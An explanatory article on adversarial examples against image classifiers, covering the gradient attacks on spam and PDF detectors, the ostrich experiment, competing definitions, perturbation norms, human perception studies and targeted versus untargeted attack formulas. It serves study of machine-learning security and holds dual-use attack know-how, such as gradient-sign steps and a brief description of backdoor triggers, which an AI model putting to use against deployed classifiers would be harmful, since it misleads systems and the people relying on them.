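# Adversarial examples and targeted misclassification in image classifiers

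## How an image classifier decides and how its weakness was found

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list ("ostrich", "stop sign", "7"). The altered picture often looks identical to the original, yet the classifier gives it a different label, and in many cases the attacker can choose that label.

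Adversarial examples are a topic in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, counts more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024. It mentions classifiers that read stop signs as speed-limit signs and face recognition systems that misidentified people wearing glasses.

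### From pixels to a label

A greyscale picture reaches the classifier as a list of brightness values, one per pixel, from 0 to 255. Colour pictures have three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Programmers usually divide each value by 255 so that it lies between 0 and 1. Images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used in much of the early work, have 28 × 28 pixels, so the classifier's input x is a list of 784 numbers.

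A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative result with zero. Training adjusts the weights. The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A digit classifier has ten logits, and AlexNet, a 2012 network for photographs, has 1,000.

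Logits can have any size or sign. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit z and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a network with three classes produces the logits 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier returns "cat".

The loss measures how far this output is from a given label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to that label. In the example, the loss is about 0.41 for "cat" and 2.41 for "fox". The formula works with any label, including a wrong one, which attackers exploit.

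In training, the label in the formula is the correct one. The gradient lists how fast the loss would change as each weight changes. Backpropagation computes it with the chain rule from calculus, working back from the loss through one layer after another. Training then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

The same calculation can go one step further back, to the pixels. For a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum g(x) = w·x + b, the gradient with respect to the image is simply the list of weights w. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, wrote out the case of a network with one hidden layer and a single output g between 0 and 1:

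∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) Σₖ wₖ hₖ(1 − hₖ) vₖᵢ

Here hₖ is the output of hidden unit k, vₖᵢ is the weight from pixel i to that unit, and wₖ is the weight from the unit to the final output. Each term of the sum multiplies the slopes along one route from the pixel to the output. The factor g(1 − g) is nearly 0 when the output is close to 0 or 1.

Anyone who has a classifier's weights can compute, for every pixel at once, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. Training changes the weights while the images stay fixed, but an attacker does the reverse, changing the image either to raise the loss on the right label or to lower the loss on a wrong one.

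### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

Whether such an attack counts as a threat depends on the threat model, which is a set of assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. Biggio and colleagues used this three-part division in 2013. The NIST taxonomy keeps this division and adds the stage at which the attack takes place, during training or after deployment.

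Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into three broad kinds of damage: making the system unusable, making it produce wrong outputs, and extracting private information from it. Adversarial examples aim at wrong outputs. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the label the attacker chose, called the target class. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, call these "error-generic" and "error-specific" attacks because security researchers had already used "targeted" for attacks on particular inputs or users. NIST's term "targeted poisoning" also uses the word in that older sense.

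An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box, which means having its weights and gradients, to black-box, which means seeing its outputs at most. NIST has a gray-box category in between, which covers, for example, an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. Few outside attackers would have white-box access, but researchers study it because it tests a system against the worst case.

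The permitted changes depend on the application. For images, researchers usually limit the size of the perturbation, which is the difference between the altered image and the original. Someone disguising a malicious program has to keep it working, which can rule out most edits, even small ones.

The permitted changes also separate three kinds of attack:

- In evasion, the attacker alters inputs to a model that has already finished training. Adversarial examples are evasion attacks.
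- In poisoning, the attacker interferes with training, most often by inserting or modifying training data.
- A backdoor is poisoning that ties a trigger pattern to a label. The attacker adds, for example, a small patch to some training images and relabels them as the target class; afterwards the model assigns that class to any image with the patch.

Vassilev and colleagues note that a backdoor attacker needs control over both training and test data, because the trigger must appear in both. An evasion attacker needs no access to training, so the classifier's weakness to evasion is harder to blame on careless data handling.

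### Spam filters and the first gradient attacks

Evasion was used against spam filters before it was used on images. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Nilesh Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues observed that data-mining algorithms assume their data source does not react to them, whereas spammers learn to defeat a filter once it is in use by changing their messages. Biggio and Roli start their history with this paper and the study by Lowd and Meek that followed it. Both concerned linear spam filters, which add up a weight for each word. A spammer could get past such a filter with a few changes, misspelling words typical of spam and adding words typical of legitimate mail, starting with those that carried the largest weights. Defenders responded by spreading the weights more evenly, so that spammers had to change more words.

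Many researchers then hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files built on a nonlinear support vector machine (SVM), a type of classifier widely used before deep learning. Their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the malicious files past it. They credited the classifier's nonlinear transformation, which they thought was hard to invert. Biggio and Roli reply that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for a nonlinear one. An attacker can use the gradient, which gives the direction in which the score changes fastest, without inverting the transformation.

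Biggio, Šrndić, Laskov and colleagues turned this into an algorithm the same year. The target classifier computes a score g(x), which is positive for malicious samples and negative for legitimate ones. The attack starts from a malicious sample and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers g, until the score stops falling. If a step takes the sample beyond a set maximum distance from its starting point, the algorithm moves it back to that limit. They wanted the lowest score within the limit, not merely a negative one, because a defender could catch a sample just past the boundary by shifting the threshold slightly.

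As an illustration they attacked a classifier that tells 3s from 7s in MNIST. The algorithm changed a 3 in steps of 10 grey levels, up to a total of 5,000 across the image. The classifier took the result for a 7, though it bore only a weak resemblance to one. (Biggio and Roli later described these images as attacks on nonlinear learners, but the 2013 paper names a linear SVM.)

The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, which the classifier judged by counting keywords in the file structure. Attackers can easily add keywords to a PDF but can hardly remove any without breaking the file, so the attack only added them. Five to ten additions almost always got a malicious file past a linear SVM. Neural networks looked much more robust at first because of the vanishing factor in the gradient formula. Far from the decision boundary, the score was nearly flat, so the descent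 stopped early. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the sample towards known harmless files, evasion of the neural networks rose, which showed that their apparent robustness had been partly a failure of the attack.

They also considered an attacker without full knowledge of the detector. This attacker collected 100 files, labelled them by querying the detector, trained a surrogate model on them and attacked the surrogate. The resulting files got past the real detector almost as often as those made with full knowledge.

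### The ostrich experiment

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) independently arrived at gradient-based attacks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. According to Biggio and Roli, they were trying to visualise what deep networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, expecting the object or its background to change visibly, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

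That contradicted a common assumption about how these networks generalise, namely that a network which labels an image correctly will also label its near neighbours correctly. To test it, Szegedy and colleagues took a clean image x, picked a target class t, and looked for the smallest perturbation δ that would make the classifier f return t:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

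The notation ‖δ‖₂ means the Euclidean length of the perturbation, m is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps every value within the legal range, so that the result is still an image. Solving this exactly is hard. They replaced the demand for label t with a penalty:

minimise c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The constant c sets how heavily the size of the perturbation counts relative to the other term. If c is large, the perturbation stays small but the image may never reach the target class. If c is small, the image reaches the target class with a larger perturbation than necessary. They searched over values of c, and for each one they ran L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method that uses gradients and an estimate of curvature built up from recent steps. They describe looking for the minimum c that works, which, read literally, would favour large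 perturbations. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the search more clearly, as choosing the c that yields the adversarial example closest to the clean image. The result is still approximate, because the method is exact only for convex losses and a neural network's loss is not convex in general.

On AlexNet, the procedure altered a row of photographs that the network had labelled correctly, and the network then labelled them all "ostrich, Struthio camelus". Szegedy and colleagues state that they chose the examples at random. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1. If they computed it as they did for their digit images, as a root-mean-square change per pixel value, that is less than two grey levels out of 255. They had to magnify the perturbations tenfold to make them visible in print.

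Random noise does far less damage than adversarial perturbations. On MNIST, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. All three linear classifiers in the same tests also failed on adversarial examples, so depth was not the cause. The one trained with the weakest penalty on large weights failed at a distortion of 0.062, about the same as the networks with two hidden layers, while the two with stronger penalties failed at 0.1 and 0.14. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) criticizes the common reading of these results as a flaw specific to deep networks.

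Other networks also misclassified the altered images, and this finding drew the most attention. Szegedy and colleagues measured this on MNIST rather than on the ostrich photographs, using small fully connected networks and splitting the 60,000 training images into two halves. They made adversarial examples for one network and fed them to two others, one with different layer sizes trained on the same half, and one with the same layer sizes trained on the other half.

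| Test images | Error, different layers, same half | Error, same layers, other half |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest successful perturbation (about 0.06) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of similar size | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| The perturbation enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At the smallest successful size, perturbations transferred weakly to a network trained on other data, though above the level of noise. Larger perturbations transferred strongly. This is roughly what one would expect, because an image that only just crosses one network's boundary has little margin for another network whose boundary lies somewhere else. Transfer between two networks with no training images in common was still surprising, and it gave attackers a reason to think they might not need the target model's weights.

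The original experiment on deep networks was a targeted attack, since the condition f(x + δ) = t requires one particular label. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes the method as a solution to "the general targeted problem". Other summaries describe an easier problem. Biggio and Roli, for example, describe finding the nearest image whose label differs from the original one. The transfer tests counted every wrong label as an error, so they do not show whether the second network would also have assigned the label the attacker chose.

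## What counts as an adversarial example

Papers on adversarial examples agree that the classifier must get the altered image wrong, but they define "wrong" in different ways. The differences hardly matter for the ostrich photographs, but they do matter when the classifier had already mislabelled the clean image or when the change is large enough to alter what the picture shows.

### Three definitions

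Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of an adversarial example in use. Here, x is the clean image, x' is the altered one, f is the classifier and c is the function that returns the true label.

- Prediction change: f(x') ≠ f(x). The classifier gives the altered image a different label from the one it gave the clean image.
- Error region: f(x') ≠ c(x'). The classifier's label for the altered image differs from that image's own true label.
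- Corrupted instance: f(x') ≠ c(x). The classifier's label for the altered image differs from the true label of the clean image.

All three definitions also require the altered image x' to lie within a set distance of the original image x. The "error region" is the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and the attacker tries to move the image into it. The "corrupted instance" definition treats x' as a damaged copy of x, and the classifier should still recover the original label from it.

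The prediction change and corrupted instance definitions are equivalent if the classifier was right about the clean image, f(x) = c(x). Corrupted instance and error region are equivalent if the alteration preserves the true label, c(x') = c(x). When both equations hold, all three definitions coincide. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) note in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that this is nearly always the case for accurate classifiers and small perturbations. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) observes that many papers never state which definition they mean.

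Take a classifier that tells cats from dogs. The definitions give these verdicts on whether x' is an adversarial example:

| Clean image | Altered image | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cat, labelled "cat" | still a cat, labelled "dog" | yes | yes | yes |
| a cat, labelled "dog" | still a cat, labelled "dog" | no | yes | yes |
| a cat, labelled "dog" | still a cat, labelled "cat" | yes | no | no |
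| a cat, labelled "cat" | now a dog, labelled "dog" | yes | no | yes |
| a cat, labelled "cat" | now a dog, labelled "cat" | no | yes | no |

Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error region definition because it is the only one of the three that guarantees the classifier has made a mistake. A perfect classifier, with f = c everywhere, has no error region, so no attacker can succeed against it. The prediction change and corrupted instance definitions could still make it look fragile, because they would count its correct answer as a failure wherever a small change turns one object into another.

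The measured robustness can also differ a lot, as they showed on a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The input is a random string of bits. The true label is 1 if certain bits are all on, and the classifier has learned a rule of the same kind, possibly with the wrong bits in it. Suppose the truth depends on 2 bits, while the classifier checks those 2 and 18 others. Its output is then almost always 0. An attacker can change that output to 1 only by switching on every one of the 20 bits that is off, which takes about 10 changes on average (with k bits in the learned rule, the exact figure is k/2 + 2⁻ᵏ). The classifier therefore looks robust when measured by prediction change. But the attacker can cause an error by switching on whichever of the 2 relevant bits are off, which takes about one change on average. The true label becomes 1 and the classifier still outputs 0, as in the last row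 of the table.

The error-region definition is hard to use in practice because it depends on c(x'), the true label of the altered image, and usually nobody has labelled that image. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* calls the definition "typically not measurable" for this reason and uses the corrupted-instance definition instead. The prediction-change definition needs no true labels, but *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) points out that neither of the two predictions it compares has to be right. That paper also gives a version of prediction change for a chosen target label.

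In practice, the true label of a photograph is whatever people say it shows. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, warn against making this part of the definition of an adversarial example. Some questions, such as whether a number is prime, have a correct answer whatever people think, and if adversarial examples were by definition inputs on which people and machines disagree, none could fool people. They reject imperceptibility as a requirement for the same reason, since a perturbation that changed a person's answer would have changed what that person perceives. They also concede that an altered photograph may not depict any real scene, which makes its true label hard to determine. They therefore treat the human label of the clean image as the right answer and keep the perturbation small.

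### Norms and budgets

The limit on the perturbation δ = x' − x is therefore what lets researchers use the old label for the new image. They measure the perturbation with a norm, and there are three common ones:

- ℓ∞, the largest change to any single value: maxᵢ |δᵢ|
- ℓ2, the Euclidean length: √(Σᵢ δᵢ²)
- ℓ0, the number of values that change at all

The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the perturbation may have. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every value, but none by more than ε. An ℓ2 budget lets the attacker spread the change thinly or concentrate it in a few places. An ℓ0 budget limits how many values change, but not by how much.

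CIFAR-10 is a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. Its usual budgets on the 0-to-1 scale are 8/255 in ℓ∞ (eight brightness levels) and 0.5 in ℓ2. ImageNet is a much larger collection, with 1,000 classes in its standard version, and its usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), for example, studied classifiers trained and tested with that budget.

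These numbers are hard to compare unless they are in the same norm. If each of d values changes by the full ε, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of ε√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a budget of 8/255 allows a length of up to 0.0314 × 55.4 = 1.74. ImageNet classifiers commonly take images with 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so a budget of 4/255 allows a length of up to 0.0157 × 388 = 6.09, which is three and a half times the CIFAR-10 maximum even though the budget per value is half as large.

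Even on CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets allow different perturbations. A perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.5 changes each value by only 2.3 levels if it is spread evenly over the image, but if it is concentrated in one value, it changes that value by 127 levels, far above the ℓ∞ limit. A perturbation that changes every value by the full ℓ∞ budget has more than three times the length that the ℓ2 budget allows. A classifier's robust accuracy in one norm therefore can't be used to infer its robust accuracy in the other.

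None of the norms measures what a person would notice. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch in which a perturbation of ℓ2 length 19 has replaced the bird with a pineapple. Random noise of the same length is imperceptible on the same photograph, so an ℓ2 limit that permits the noise also permits the pineapple. The same problem will arise in any image collection with small objects, because a short perturbation is enough to cover a small object.

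A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is out of reach in practice. Suppose that a distance always placed images of the same object closer together than images of different objects. Anyone could then label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour and would never be wrong, so building the distance is as hard as building the perfect classifier. (Whether real attackers would keep to a small norm at all is a separate dispute.)

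### Images that the classifier already got wrong

A classifier with 80% accuracy mislabels a fifth of its test images without any attack. Each of these images is an adversarial example with δ = 0 under the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions. The prediction-change definition excludes them, but would count one that had been altered so that the classifier labels it correctly. *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) looked for images that a classifier mislabels until an imperceptible change corrects the label, and called them "natural adversarial images".

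Tramèr and colleagues define adversarial examples only for images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. Robust accuracy, by contrast, counts every mislabelled clean image as a failure. For example, Reznik and colleagues list an ImageNet classifier, Swin-L, that labelled 79.7% of 1,000 images correctly without an attack and 62.3% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with perturbations of up to 4/255. Its failure rate under attack was 37.7%, but the attack caused less than half of those failures. AutoAttack succeeded on about 22% of the images that the classifier originally labelled correctly.

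### When the change alters the object

If someone redraws a 3 as a 5 and the classifier answers "5", the classifier has not been fooled, although the image would count as a successful attack under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. The opposite case, in which the classifier still answers "3" after the digit has become a 5, has attracted more research. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) calls such an image an invariance-based adversarial example. The prediction stays the same, f(x') = f(x), but the true label changes, c(x') ≠ c(x). Ordinary adversarial examples exploit a classifier's oversensitivity to irrelevant changes, whereas these work because the classifier is not sensitive enough to relevant ones. Of the three definitions, only the error-region definition covers them.

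An extreme case is a classifier that returns the same label for every image. If adversarial examples are defined by a change in prediction, this classifier is perfectly robust, though useless, because no perturbation can change its answer. A less extreme classifier turns every pixel of an MNIST digit fully black or fully white before classifying it. This removes most small perturbations, so the classifier is very robust in ℓ∞. But Jacobsen and colleagues show two images that a person reads as different digits and that become identical after this conversion.

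Tramèr and colleagues, an overlapping group, tested how often this happens with MNIST classifiers that people regarded as robust. For each digit, their program found the closest training image from another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then changed the digit to resemble that image as much as the budget allowed. In the ℓ0 version, it divided the difference between the two images into clusters of pixels and tried adding different combinations of them. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

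| Alteration | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, by program (median 25 pixels among successes) | 55% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3, by program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4, by program | 37% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

When ℓ0 alterations changed the label people gave an image, an undefended network gave the new label too 80% of the time. The defended networks did so 27% to 58% of the time, though some of these defences had never been claimed to resist changes of that kind.

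One classifier came with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test images, no ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.4 can change its correct answer. On the 100 images that the program had altered within that budget, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time. It matched the label people gave the altered images only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction says 60%), and 12% of the time on the hand-made images. The proof is sound, but it guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same, and for many of these images the correct answer had changed.

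Tramèr and colleagues argue that this trade-off is unavoidable with any norm that does not match human judgement. Let ε* be the distance from a clean image to the nearest image with a different true label. With a mismatched norm, some images of the original object lie further away than ε*. A classifier robust only up to ε* can still fail on those images, while one robust beyond ε* must give the original label to at least one image of a different object.

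It is less clear how much this matters for photographs. A budget of 0.4 lets each pixel change by 102 levels out of 255, compared with the usual 8 or 4 for photographs, and MNIST digits are nearly all black and white. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved robustness to large perturbations. They report that training against ℓ∞ budgets below 0.1 already made networks more prone to the invariance error, but 0.1 is still about 25 levels. For photographs, they cite work by others that used perturbations at least twice the usual size, in which 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain and 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10.

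### Patterns, photographs and noise

Some inputs that fool classifiers are made without starting from a clean image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, generated pictures with an evolutionary algorithm. It mutated images at random and kept a mutant whenever the network gave it a higher confidence score for some class than any earlier image had received for that class. On MNIST, fewer than 50 generations produced patterns that looked nothing like digits but that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

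AlexNet was harder to fool with pixel-by-pixel noise. After 20,000 generations the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes was about 22%, although 45 classes had reached 99%. A second version of the algorithm produced images with regular shapes and repeated motifs, and reached a median confidence of 88% after 5,000 generations. Many of these images contained features of the target class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or a grid of buttons for a remote control. Nguyen and colleagues also retrained MNIST networks with an extra class for fooling images, but the algorithm still produced new images that fooled them.

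Prediction change and corrupted instance do not apply here, because both refer to a clean image x. The error region applies if the true label can be "none of these", and Tramèr and colleagues include such a "garbage class" in their version of c. But a classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot give that answer, so it is wrong about every meaningless picture. Its confidence in those wrong labels is the surprising part. Reznik and colleagues consider fooling images a poor test of whether networks and people draw the same boundaries between objects, since the network was never trained to separate objects from non-objects.

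Unaltered photographs, by contrast, have a true label. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected 7,500 of them in a test set named ImageNet-A. They downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network. They discarded a photograph if either network classified any of ten crops correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often any one confusion could appear and picked clear images by hand. They began with 81,413 dragonfly photographs, had 8,925 left after the networks' filter, and kept 80.

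DenseNet-121, a network that was not used in the selection, labelled about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly. Ordinary classifiers reach 90% or more on normal ImageNet photographs of the same classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy on ImageNet-A at roughly 90%, based on their own graduate students. The low score is partly due to the selection, which kept only images that a similar network got wrong, but it also shows that the two networks share weaknesses. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) traces much of the difficulty to large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds. Accuracy rose to 54% with a network that first locates the object. These scores come from networks of 2019 to 2021 and are weak evidence about current ones.

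Every ImageNet-A photograph qualifies as an adversarial example under the error-region condition alone. Jacobsen and colleagues would exclude these photographs because their definitions require that an adversary's algorithm produced x' from x, a requirement they added to keep out ordinary misclassifications. Hendrycks and colleagues reply in effect that an adversary can also choose images instead of editing them. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, but results for edited images do not carry over to chosen ones. ImageNet-A has no perturbation δ and no perturbation budget, and adversarial training, which helps against small perturbations, lowered accuracy on it.

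Random noise can be as large as an adversarial perturbation, but no attacker chooses it. The definitions are met if any x' within the budget succeeds, whereas adding noise tries a single x' picked blindly. For a linear classifier with score w·x + b, a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If δ points along w, the change is ‖w‖‖δ‖. If δ points in a random direction, the change is typically smaller by a factor of about √d, so the noise has to be about √d times as long to change the score as much. That factor is 28 for an MNIST digit and 388 for an ImageNet photograph. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves a result of this form for linear classifiers, and Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extends it to nonlinear ones whose boundaries are not too curved. But Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence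 of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors in noise and adversarial examples are two forms of one phenomenon.

### Whether the images sway people

The discussion above assumes that a small perturbation doesn't change how people judge an image. Elsayed and colleagues tested this with 38 people. They gave each of ten networks an extra layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does, then made targeted perturbations against all ten at once. The perturbations had an ℓ∞ size of 32 levels, which was large enough to notice but too small to change which object a person saw when given time to look. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering masks, and the viewer pressed a button to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

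People made more mistakes on the perturbed images than on clean ones. To test whether poorer image quality explained this, Elsayed and colleagues also showed images with the same perturbation flipped upside down. The flipped version hardly affected the networks, and people did better on it too. For cats and dogs, 22 of 35 viewers were less accurate with the perturbation the right way up than flipped, as were 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, viewers might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane with a perturbation of 40 levels towards "dog". In all three groups, viewers chose the class the perturbation targeted more often than chance.

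*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a brief-exposure experiment in which the perturbation raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control (95% confidence interval; Cohen's d = 0.66, a medium effect). This is probably a reanalysis of the earlier data, not a replication, because several researchers worked on both papers and the number of participants is the same, overall and in each group.

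Their other three experiments were new, with about 390 people in each, and used perturbations of 2 to 16 levels with no time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class, such as a cat. In the first experiment, the networks' choice was the version perturbed towards the photograph's true class, and the alternative was perturbed away from it. In the second, the alternative carried a mirror image of the perturbation in the networks' choice. In the third, the two versions were perturbed towards different wrong classes, so a participant might have to choose the more cat-like of two pictures of an omelette. Averaged over perturbation sizes, participants' choices matched the networks' 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in the first experiment and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two.

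The effect is reliable but small. With perturbations of 2 levels, participants in the omelette-type experiment chose the version that the attack favoured 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked what a single image showed, people made few errors even at 16 levels. This low error rate supports the usual assumption that c(x') = c(x) at 8/255, at least for perturbations made against ordinary networks.

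*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) disputes the assumption for a different target, a defended classifier that combines several resolutions of the same image. It reports that successful attacks on this classifier within 8/255 "not infrequently" changed what people saw as well. If so, benchmarks record some reasonable answers as failures. The claim rests on inspection of successful attacks, which is much weaker evidence than Veerabadran's experiments. The two are compatible, though, since perturbations may well have to look more like the new class to fool a robust classifier.

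Studies of more conspicuous images have reached conflicting conclusions. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could anticipate a machine's label for a wide range of fooling images, including television static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attributed most of that agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by a short list of possible answers. When they controlled for those factors, agreement fell to near chance.

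Reznik and colleagues asked the converse question, whether classifiers that resist small perturbations categorise images as people do. They took four robust ImageNet classifiers, two at a time, and used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which the two gave different answers. Sixty people then chose between those answers. On the pictures made to divide it from another classifier, each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority of other participants matched a person's choice about 85% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be near 50%, because exactly one of the two matched the person's choice on every picture. One classifier could still have matched people much more often than its rivals, but none did. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants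 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

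## Untargeted and targeted attacks

Untargeted and targeted attacks mostly use the same algorithms and differ in what they optimise. Let y be the true label of a clean image x, and t the target class. For a perturbation budget ε, the two problems are:

untargeted: maximise loss(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

targeted: minimise loss(x + δ, t) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In both, x + δ must also be a valid image. (Szegedy and colleagues posed the targeted problem the other way round, fixing the label and looking for the smallest δ.)

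### Raising one loss or lowering another

In the algorithms, the difference appears as a change of sign. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, used these steps:

untargeted: x + α · sign(∇loss(x, y))

targeted: x − α · sign(∇loss(x, t))

Here ∇loss is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, and α is the step size. The untargeted step raises the loss for the true label, and the targeted step lowers the loss for the target label.

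The two losses also push the logits in different ways. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the list of class probabilities, with 1 subtracted at the label used in the loss. Suppose the earlier network, which gave cat, dog and fox probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, is shown a cat. An untargeted attack raises the loss for "cat", which pushes the cat logit down with a weight of 0.33, dog up with 0.24 and fox up with 0.09. An attack targeting "fox" lowers the loss for that label, which pushes fox up with a weight of 0.91, cat down with 0.67 and dog down with 0.24. The untargeted attack therefore raises dog more than fox, while the targeted attack lowers dog.

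An untargeted attack is easier in theory, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one. But *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends trying both, because aiming at each wrong class in turn sometimes works better than a single untargeted attack. AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, partly follows this advice. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) uses targeted versions of two of AutoAttack's attacks and aims them at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. One reason was to reduce computation, since the untargeted version of one of them, FAB, needs gradients for every class, while the targeted version considers only the boundary between the target and the correct class.

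Cross-entropy is an imperfect guide to whether the label has changed. Once the target's probability passes one half, a targeted attack has certainly succeeded. The true label's probability, however, can fall far below one half without causing an error, because the rest may be spread over hundreds of wrong classes. Many attacks therefore minimise a margin between scores. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, give both versions, which with z(k) for the score of class k are:

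untargeted: z(y) − the largest z(k) among all k ≠ y

targeted: the largest z(k) among all k ≠ t − z(t)

Either attack has succeeded once its margin is negative.

With only two classes, untargeted and targeted attacks have the same goal. If the only labels are "cat" and "dog", the only wrong label for a cat is "dog". *Security Matters* (2018) makes this point about intrusion detection, where the classifier usually has two possible outputs and the target is implied. Because the two probabilities add up to 1, any change that raises the loss for "cat" lowers the loss for "dog", and the two sign steps above are identical.

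### An example with three classes

The goals of untargeted and targeted attacks can differ once there are three classes. For example, suppose a linear classifier has two inputs, no bias terms, and the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) for its three classes. The inputs can take any value, including negative ones. For the input (1, 0.6), the logits are 1, 0.6 and −1.6, so the classifier predicts class 1, which we assume is correct.

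The smallest change that takes the input out of class 1 takes it into class 2. The input crosses the boundary between these classes where its two values become equal, and the nearest such point is (0.8, 0.8), at an ℓ2 distance of 0.283.

Suppose the attacker wants class 3 instead. The logit for class 3 first equals that of class 1 at a distance of 1.163, at the point (−0.04, 0.08). But the logits there are −0.04, 0.08 and −0.04, so the classifier outputs class 2. The target class's logit must exceed those of all other classes, not just the original one. The nearest point where class 3 ties with both other classes is (0, 0), at a distance of 1.166, about four times the untargeted distance.

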